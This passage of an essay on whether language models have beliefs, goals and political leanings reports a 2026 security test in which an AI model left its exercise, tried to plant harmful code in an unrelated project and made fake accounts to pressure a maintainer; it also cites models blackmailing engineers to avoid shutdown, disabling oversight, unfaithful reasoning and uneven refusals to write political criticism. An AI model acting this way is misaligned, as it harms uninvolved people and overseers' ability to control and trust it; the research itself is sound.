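If random choices would earn 20 points and a model earns 65 when its skills predict 80, its score is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.75. A model could lose points, for instance, by measuring each block only once even though it was able to average several measurements.

Most of the models Everitt and colleagues tested were not fully goal-directed. Their scores were fairly consistent from task to task, and encouraging prompts changed them only moderately. That consistency suggests that goal-directedness is a real trait of a model, separate from skill. But the tests measured how well models pursued goals set by others, so they do not show whether the models had any goals of their own.

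Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety made a bolder claim the same year, under the name "utility engineering". They collected 500 descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They then fitted a standard statistical model in which each outcome x has an average value μ and a spread σ:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

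Φ converts a difference in value into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the squared spreads add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. The formula fits badly if preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Circular preferences became rarer as models grew more capable, and their probability fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models have coherent value systems and that some of these are disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it valued lives in some countries far above lives in others.

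Critics mainly object to the wording and format of the questions. Some models choose whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent between the two. They regard always choosing the first option as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick one, but it could also be a habit unrelated to the outcomes. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the preferences LLMs express in surveys vary greatly with how the questions are presented. Forced choices are a particular problem with questions about human lives. A model that would otherwise say all lives are equally valuable must still choose one, and a slight bias repeated over thousands of choices can produce a neat ranking.

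Coherent answers are also not enough to show that a model has desires, because desires have to guide what a system does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked the largest models open-ended questions, the models picked the outcome with the highest fitted value a little over 60% of the time. Their choices were somewhat connected to their stated preferences, but answering a question is still very different from acting.

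### Long tasks and three doubts

Better evidence comes from tasks that take many steps. Goldstein and Levinstein first considered games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Mei and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer if it had previously played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein now put more weight on coding agents, which break an objective into parts and work through them across many files. Many of these agents write out a plan and then follow it.

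In March 2025 the research group METR estimated that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that took skilled people about 50 minutes, and that the length of such tasks had been doubling roughly every seven months. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more. Such work is hard to describe without mentioning something like an intention, because the agent has to keep a goal fixed while it works out how to reach it, discards options that don't fit and returns to the plan after setbacks.

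Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless give three reasons for doubt. One is that a user's prompt sets the agent's goals, so any desires we attribute to the agent depend on the user's instructions. But this counts against desires more than against intentions, because people often form intentions because someone told them to, as the civil servant did. Agents also set themselves intermediate goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) mentions agents that decide, without being told, to download a software library because it would help with a coding problem.

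Another reason to doubt that models have intentions is that an agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and so has no lasting set of beliefs and aims. But a patient who forms no new memories can still intend to make a cup of tea. Bratman thought people need intentions because they have to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later, and an agent on a long task has that need within a single session. An agent can also leave itself notes, although part of its plan is then in a file and not in the model.

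The most serious doubt is that post-training produces only shallow dispositions, a point Goldstein and Levinstein take from Raphaël Millière. Pretraining, post-training, the system prompt and the user's request all influence an agent's behaviour in different ways, and none clearly takes priority. If so, an agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork of separate habits. A person who intends to finish a job and also cares about not hurting anyone will limit how they do the job to avoid causing harm. An agent might discuss harm sensibly in one setting but disregard it in another, because different training produced the two habits.

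### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally limit the model's help with hacking. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get harmful code into an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

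The model had an objective and kept searching for ways to achieve it. It is harder to say whether it intended to harm a real person, because it wrote that its targets were characters in the exercise. If it believed that, it was in Louis's position. In its first account of the incident, UK AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its working text with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. In some runs they let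 the model continue with a simulated internet. In others they asked it instead about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, the model said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But the clarifications did not change what it did. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

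Nobody reports running the most important counterfactual test, which would be to give the model the protected data and see whether it dropped the attack. It probably would have, since the attack had no other evident use. If so, gaining access through the maintainer's project was an intended means, and the harm to the maintainer was a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. The clarifications tested whether avoiding that side effect mattered to the model's choice, and apparently it mattered very little. An explicit prohibition mattered much more, since the model stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

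This fits the worry that a model's dispositions may be shallow. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in acceptable conduct may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they couldn't examine that training. If a person called an act harmful and then did it, we would think them hypocritical or weak-willed. Both descriptions assume that a single set of beliefs and values lies behind what the person says and does, and the experiment raises doubt about whether this is true of the model.

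Six of the seven models the researchers compared in this way often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in just three models. They also ran eight models through 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final, harmful step in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the others in 8% or fewer.

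Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never attempted the harmful step, but later models also wrote more often that someone might be testing their conduct. They may avoid harm more reliably or recognise tests better. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because it wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' outputs were fabricated.

### Motives, selection and illusion

Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's conduct as a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its replies, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, though real programmers use these just as commonly. Some of its arguments were circular. For example, it argued that a fair exercise must be solvable, so this route into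 the network must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, it described the maintainer as simulated more often the longer it worked.

There is good evidence for the bias, but the motive behind it is an inference. The researchers suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion allows a task to continue, because models that reasoned this way finished more tasks. That would explain why the arguments lean one way even if the model isn't protecting any aim. Both explanations could be true, since selection might be how a model comes to have a motive, but the experiments don't show that this happened.

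A year earlier, Summerfield and colleagues at the same institute warned against inferring hidden aims too quickly from odd behaviour. They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people would not endorse, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and excited researchers collected similar stories. Then Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. Nobody had seriously tested the more mundane hypothesis that the animals signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted.

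Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of AI: too much reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories and unwarranted descriptions of AI in mental terms. In one experiment, researchers told a model to "achieve YOUR goal at all costs" and then gave it a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. A model that disables the mechanism may be following its instructions literally.

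Models' written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to why they act. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which a hint often led a model to change its answer, but its reasoning mentioned relying on the hint in only 20–30% of those cases. Likewise, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was simulated, but this may have had little to do with why it continued.

The July study meets these standards fairly well. The researchers started with an anecdote, but then repeated the situation hundreds of times, varied one thing in steps and compared several models. They disclose that they chose some of the quoted reasoning for clarity. However, they relied on another LLM to classify the results, and in explaining the bias as motivated reasoning, they don't specify what behaviour would show that it had some other source. A useful control would be to put the same questions about the maintainer to a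 model that had no task to finish. If the bad arguments disappeared, the task would be their likely cause.

The sceptical review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares the impression that a chatbot has intentions to seeing faces in clouds, and calls it "linguistic pareidolia". People readily attribute aims to things that have none. In a classic experiment, people who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Cappelen and Dever point out that the impression of a mind soon fades with the early chatbot ELIZA but not with an LLM. Freire and colleagues reply that a more convincing performance might only strengthen the illusion.

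They are right that the impression is poor evidence. But the rabbit experiment and the replays of the July test don't rely on anyone's impression of a conversation, and the triangles, unlike the model, had no internal plans that a researcher could edit. Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for systems that pursue specified goals with some autonomy, because it doesn't imply human-like intentions or moral responsibility. The term fits the July test in that people chose the objective. But nobody chose the method, and to predict what the agent would try next, the testers would have had to consider what it was still trying to achieve.

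## Whether beliefs and goals belong to the network, the conversation or the character

In the July 2026 security test, Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, although every run used the same weights. Whether "the model" intended to leave the exercise depends on what "the model" refers to.

In a claim about what a model believes or intends, "the model" could refer to the network, which would then have a single set of beliefs and goals across all its conversations. It could also refer to one conversation or run, in which case nine agents may have intended to leave and 34 others didn't. Or it could refer to the character the network is writing as, which is usually a helpful assistant with a name such as Claude, though the same network will write as a pirate if someone asks.

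The character Claude appears in a vast number of conversations, and one conversation can contain several characters. If a user asks for a dialogue between an astronomer and a flat-earther, the network writes both "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat", and people don't regard this as the network contradicting itself. When the chatbot then says in its own voice that the Earth is round, it may be expressing a belief, or the assistant may be just another character the network is playing.

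### Role play and the guessing game

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that the helpful assistant described in the system prompt is another character the model plays. Suppose a model whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. On this view, the model is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018 who would believe this, but it doesn't believe it itself.

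Unlike most actors, a model may play a part that hasn't been fixed in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with 20 questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers that it isn't alive, fits in one hand and belongs in a kitchen. When the player gives up, the chatbot says it was a corkscrew. If the player then regenerates that last reply, the answer may be a teaspoon, which fits the earlier answers equally well. A person who had thought of a corkscrew would say "corkscrew" again. The chatbot had only kept its answers consistent, without ever settling on an object.

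Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character is unsettled. Early in a conversation, the text fits many characters, including an honest expert and a fraud who hasn't yet made a revealing mistake, and each reply rules some of them out. They call these characters simulacra, and they call the model, together with the loop that samples from it, a simulator. They describe the 

system as "role-play all the way down", meaning that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own that it pursues through the characters.

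They also use regeneration to tell apart kinds of false statement. A made-up answer tends to change each time, while a mistake stored in the weights, like the one about France, stays the same. A model playing a liar may also repeat itself, but it has to tell different lies to people who know different things. A dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age, so one person posing as both buyers could expose the lie.

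The guessing game is weaker evidence about today's chatbots. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could record its chosen object in a hidden monologue, and many models now write out reasoning before they answer. Shanahan and colleagues were also describing base models, and they say fine-tuning, which all widely used chatbots have had, might break down the distinction between simulator and character.

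### The assistant as a selected character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to post-trained models. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, because predicting a story requires some model of what the people in it want. In one of their examples, a base model completes a story in which Linda hopes her former colleague David will recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. Post-training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant.

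Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think that attributing beliefs to the network is risky but that attributing them to the Assistant is sensible, just as it is sensible to say that David, a character in a story, wants the job. The comparison doesn't show that the Assistant actually has beliefs, because saying what David wants helps a reader follow the story even though David doesn't exist.

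The account does make predictions, though. It implies that training a model on a reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. The models then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world, which makes sense if planting security holes is what a malicious character would do. Models trained on the same code, but with prompts that explicitly asked for insecure code, didn't show this broad change. The difference seems to have come from what the code implied about its writer.

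Character traits are real features of the network's computation in at least one sense, since researchers can measure and change them. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity, or directions, that control a model's character traits. Marks and colleagues report that these traits include "evil", sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate, and that both prompts and training data can shift a model along these directions. Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", a direction that encodes a model's identity as an AI assistant. Base models also have this direction, where it represents helpful human characters. Steering a model the opposite way can make it respond as if it were not an AI.

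### How far a change of character spreads

If the Assistant were one well-integrated character, teaching it to behave well in one setting should improve its behaviour in others. But Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

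The content of the training strongly affects how a model behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which models had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model directly on similar cases improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas was less similar to the test, but reduced misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

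In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as truthfulness. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the improvement extended to subjects outside the training, and the model was less affected by prompts meant to give it a bad character. The results on other models were much weaker.

Training on a narrow set of bad code can change a model broadly, while deliberate attempts to improve one often don't. This may be partly because a model that already behaves well has little room to get better and a lot of room to get worse. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that the newer models they tested had less room for improvement, though they also blame the quality of their training data.

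A defender of persona selection could add that a good answer to a familiar kind of test question implies only that the speaker knows which answer is expected, whereas thoughtful advice on many dilemmas implies that the speaker cares. This fits Kutasov's results, but such explanations are easy to think of afterwards, and this one would be more convincing if someone used it to predict which training effects would spread. Alternatively, "the Assistant" may be a name for many separate habits, which would make it unlikely to have one set of beliefs and goals. Betley's result counts against the extreme version of that view, because unconnected habits shouldn't all change together.

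### Whether anything lies behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything the system does. On what they call the shoggoth view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

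Models' behaviour outside conversations counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model treated it as part of a computer file and completed the file. Like a base model, it showed no sign of pursuing a goal.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide Claude's task. If it lands heads, Claude is to work out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, Claude is to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped at "it came up", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the *user's* sentence. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants of the experiment, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to a task Claude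 prefers, while its base model typically gave that outcome a probability close to 50%.

So the Assistant's preference affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. The network itself may have acquired the preference. But the Assistant's traits might also affect whatever the network writes, or the network might have learned to predict that conversations go the way the Assistant would like. All three explanations predict "heads", so that result doesn't show which is right.

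### The conversation as a virtual entity

David Chalmers argues that what we talk to is between the network and the character. According to his abstract for Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix to say that we can interpret a system's behaviour as a believer's, without claiming that it really believes anything. He argues that these quasi-agents are virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation.

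In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) lists the options Chalmers considers: the model, an instance of it running on particular hardware, a virtual instance, and the thread of a conversation. The model seems too general, because it is the same for users who have had completely different conversations. A hardware instance doesn't fit either, because one machine can serve many users at once and different machines can handle successive messages in the same chat.

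*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart. Many machines around the world implement the cart, yet shoppers can add things to it and see what it contains, so it would be strange to conclude that there is no cart. Chalmers also draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, whose characters have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. One brain then supports two streams of memory, and each stream seems to be someone different.

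Congdon complains that Chalmers focuses on the systems' mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. Even the mechanics are more complicated than the shopping cart analogy suggests. Regenerating a reply splits a conversation into two versions with the same past. Some services let users switch models mid-conversation, which keeps the text but replaces the network, and some chatbots carry notes from one conversation into the next. Chalmers's view gives a clear answer in ordinary cases, but in cases like these the number of interlocutors seems partly a matter of choice.

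### Separate agents or one hidden goal

Goldstein and Levinstein suggested treating each conversation as a separate agent to reconcile unstable answers with real beliefs. If someone asks a chatbot for poetry one day and a game of chess the next, then on this view the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. This accounts for disagreements between conversations, but not for a model that abandons the claim that the Earth is round halfway through one. Saying that a new agent has taken over at that point doesn't solve the problem, because if every change of answer creates a new agent, no behaviour could ever count as unstable.

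The proposal also makes it look like a coincidence that almost all these agents think Burundi lies south of Rwanda. They agree because they run on the same weights. It seems more natural to attribute lasting information to the network and temporary aims, such as winning a particular game of chess, to the conversation.

Goldstein and Levinstein also suggested that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied answers. If so, answers should vary with what users seem to want. Sycophantic answers do, but choosing whichever option comes first probably pleases nobody, and neither does changing an answer from a corkscrew to a teaspoon. That goal can therefore explain only some of the instability.

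Where it does apply, Goldstein and Levinstein take the varied answers as evidence of lying. Marks and colleagues describe how a system could mislead people without any of its characters lying. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice, a character who knows what happened and pretends not to. Or it could play an honest Alice most of the time and, whenever the Olympics come up, switch to Bob, who sincerely doesn't know because his knowledge stops in 2020.

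A simple mechanism that switched characters until the user seemed engaged could pursue engagement in the same way, even though no character wanted it. That goal would belong to the network, and it would be more like a thermostat's goal than a person's desire, because the mechanism might do nothing except switch characters.

### Evidence that could separate the candidates

Researchers could apply a truth probe while a model writes the dialogue between the astronomer and the flat-earther. If the probe marked "The Earth is round" as true throughout the dialogue, that would suggest the network holds the belief. If the reading changed with each speaker, it would make more sense to attribute beliefs to the characters. If the reading depended on what earlier text had established but not on who was speaking, attributing them to the conversation would make the most sense.

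In Slocum's experiments, a false claim in the system prompt was usually enough to change a probe's reading, so the state the probe detected must depend on the context as well as on the network. This only partly answers the question, because a network might track both what is true and what the current speaker thinks, just as Othello-GPT tracks which player each disc belongs to. Different probes could then detect different ones.

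The same approach could distinguish Alice from Bob. If a model's activations contained the results of the 2024 Olympics while it denied knowing them, and changing those activations affected how it evaded the question, Alice pretending not to know would be the better explanation. To test where a goal belongs, researchers could change the character in the middle of a task. A plan would belong to the run if it survived the change and to the character if it disappeared. The answer may well differ from one state to another.

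### Real acts by a played character

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a make-believe, as the lines of a play do. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) presents a rival view, that characters are real, have minds, and emerge as the user and the LLM each try to predict the other and to be predictable. The paper takes no position on whether characters are conscious. Its minimal claim is that we can make sense of them as having minds, so it may be useful to treat them as if they had beliefs and desires that last through a conversation. An interpretationist might need little more than that to say that characters have beliefs, but a representationalist would want to know which internal states play the role of those beliefs.

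Fictional characters can't normally do anything to us. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* points out that Tolkien's story affects readers but Frodo himself doesn't, whereas an LLM responds to a user's own words. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once the role play has real effects. If a chatbot tricks someone into sending real money, that person loses the money even if the chatbot was only playing a role.

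Whether a system intends an effect depends more on whether it adjusts what it does to bring the effect about than on whether the effect is real. A candle in a play can burn down the theatre without any actor or character intending it. The actor playing Hamlet doesn't check that Polonius is dead, and if the sword misses, the scene goes on. But a chatbot playing a fraudster might check whether the payment has arrived, suggest another bank if the first one blocks it, and stop once it has the money. By Ward and colleagues' counterfactual test, it would intend to get the money.

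The chatbot may check the account because it aims to get the money, or it may only be role-playing, since a well-written fraudster would also check. These explanations imply different choices when good fiction differs from effective action. Fictional criminals choose dramatic methods and often get caught because the plot requires it. If the chatbot kept choosing a dull method that worked over a dramatic one that didn't, the aim of getting the money would explain its choices better than the story would. That aim would be real even if the fraudster's name and childhood were invented, and the best candidate for having it would be the system carrying out the plan in that conversation.

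## How political leanings get into a model's answers

Political slant is a systematic tendency of answers to favour one side, by some stated measure. A chatbot's answer about the minimum wage can favour one side even if the network, the conversation and the character have no political aim. Slant can enter at every stage between the training text and the reply. Somebody chooses it at some of these stages, and at the rest it is a side effect of a choice about something else.

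### The text a model learns from

Researchers can find out whether training text causes slant by changing the text and nothing else. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with two small language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They further trained copies of each model on six collections of left-leaning, right-leaning and other material from news sites and the discussion site Reddit, after filtering out hateful posts. They then scored the copies on the political compass test, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people between −10 and 10 on economic issues and, separately, on social ones.

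Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's political leaning. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller, and training for longer on more partisan text didn't drive the models to the extremes. The training text also affected hate speech detection, a task that isn't openly political. Copies trained on left-leaning text tended to be better at recognising hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while copies trained on right-leaning text tended to be better at recognising it against men and white people.

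In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models and used two LLMs to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned either way, but these included 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The classifiers missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

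Ceron and colleagues also used statements from European voting-advice questionnaires to measure the models' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data was 0.88. But eight issues are few for a correlation, and the pretraining collections were so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model's stances would probably match one it wasn't trained on almost as well. The result is consistent with models absorbing the leanings of their data, but it doesn't isolate that effect.

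In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained copies of Llama 2 13B on Chinese text. Some copies received news articles scripted by the Chinese government, some received unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and some received other Chinese web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, a copy gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that it was not.

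Text of this kind is already common in training data. Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of one open data set to articles that the state had scripted or selected. These were only 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies. The share can be much higher in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports a share of up to 17.8% for Uyghur, counting only text from state media outlets.

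The Chinese government chose what its newspapers would print, but Waight and colleagues think its influence on LLMs has so far been unintentional. Developers trained on the web without setting out to adopt a government's opinions. Some developers do make political choices when selecting training data. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data, partly because Russian law suppresses opposing views, which makes Russian web text one-sided on some topics. Leaving the propaganda in would also have affected the model's politics, so the developers couldn't have avoided influencing them.

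### Raters, examples and rewards

Post-training adds the preferences of the people who write and rate replies. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models' answers to 1,498 American opinion-poll questions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their score for one question is

match = 1 − W/(N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers and W measures how far one would have to move the model's probabilities along the scale of answers to reproduce the group's. Suppose there are four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second scores 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores 0.

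OpenAI's base model davinci matched liberals and very conservative people about equally well, scoring 0.774 and 0.772. The post-trained text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, especially very conservative people, scoring 0.721 and 0.661. One reason is that it tended to give the same answer to a question nearly every time, while people within any group disagree. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden with a probability above 99%. However, it expressed conservative views on religion.

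Later work by Ceron and colleagues suggests that post-training mostly strengthens a leaning that is already there, although the earlier result made post-training look like the main source. They could follow OLMo 3 through each stage of training because its developers had published the data. The base model's stances already leaned the same way as those of the post-trained versions. The post-training data contained proportionally fewer political documents than the pre-training data but was more lopsided, with 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one among the example replies and 4.5 among the preference data. Base models follow instructions poorly, which makes any stance look weaker than it is, and this may be part of why Santurkar's base models seemed balanced. OLMo 3 is only one model family, and other developers' data may differ.

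Raters' politics can't be the whole explanation. Developers often use ratings to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) instead used sets of everyday, encyclopedic and scientific facts to train reward models to score true statements above false ones. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four sets of facts. The gap was usually wider in larger models.

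To test whether partisan content among the facts caused the lean, Fulay and colleagues looked for political content and removed what they found. It made up only about 2% of one set and under 1% of the others, and the lean remained after its removal. They also considered style. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, for instance, a reward model could respond to the word instead of the politics. If style were the cause, a very simple model that only tracks short sequences of words should lean the same way. It did for the facts that LLMs had written, but the other three sets showed no clear relationship.

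That leaves the possibility of a real association between the facts and one side's claims. Some of the left-leaning statements may simply have been more accurate. Or the models may have learned in pretraining that factually accurate text also tends to lean left, whether or not its political claims are true. Fulay and colleagues did not establish the cause. Their models all started from Pythia, and Ceron and colleagues later found that Pythia's pretraining text had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four pretraining collections they examined. That makes the pretraining explanation more plausible, but nobody has shown that it is correct. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so it might also have made one side's sound more factual.

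The truth-trained models' lean varied by topic. They favoured left-leaning statements on labour unions and renewable energy but right-leaning ones on taxation and the death penalty. On the minimum wage they showed almost no lean, whereas reward models trained on ordinary human preferences favoured the left-leaning statements. A general preference for the left would not explain these differences between topics. Nobody chose the truth-trained models' lean, since the researchers had selected the training facts to be as objective as possible.

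### The developer and the language

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked popular models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then compared the moral judgements in the descriptions. The judgements differed between models from different parts of the world, and among American models over progressive values. The same model's judgements also varied with the language used. The researchers concluded that a model's stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview.

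The title goes further than these comparisons can support. Companies in different countries also train on different text, so differences between their models may not come from the creators' beliefs. When one model gives different judgements in two languages, its creators' worldview is an unlikely explanation, because the same people created it.

Later work suggests that a model's political leanings depend partly on the text available in each language. Waight and colleagues had nine people compare pairs of answers from commercial models without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. The raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time. The researchers also examined 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere, and found that the less free a country's press, the more favourably models described its government in its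 own language compared with English. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the analysis with current models for the blog solomonmg and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. The developer, or at least its choice of data, still matters. Of the nine models Messing compared, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was the most favourable to China in both languages.

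Models can favour governments by refusing to write criticism of them, as well as by praising them. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions. The models refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which punish such criticism, and 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, which rarely or never do. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping.

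When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, the models that gave one were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, so it would be wrong to conclude that they preferred autocrats. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, but often because of the danger or legal risk. A single score for "bias towards the West" would not have shown the difference between what the models would write and what they would recommend.

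Something in the models' training seems the most likely cause of the refusals. The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, through a programming interface, with a one-line system prompt and the cloud providers' safety filters switched off, so the refusals didn't come from a chatbot app's instructions, the user's language or the law where the user was. The Board couldn't tell whether the cause was the training text, the safety training or a deliberate restriction. The models' own explanations don't settle this, because they can be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's answers sometimes stated that it didn't make such material about any political leader, but it did make flyers about Trump.

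Developers' choices probably account for some of the variation between models. Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% of the requests about the freer countries and 30% of those about the restrictive ones, while GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The Board also attributes a model's general readiness to give political opinions largely to its developer. Claude models, which Anthropic says it trains to be politically even-handed, often declined to give a yes or no, while Grok 4 Fast almost never declined.

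### Instructions and search results

A system prompt can change a chatbot's slant within minutes, without any training. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. As Waight and colleagues recount, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a particular political topic. The company called the change unauthorised, but someone had evidently chosen the slant.

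Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, used system prompts to give five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona substantially changed the position a model took before it received any information about the user. It had much less effect on how far the model's answers shifted in response to the user's politics, so telling a chatbot to be a centrist may not stop it from agreeing with partisans.

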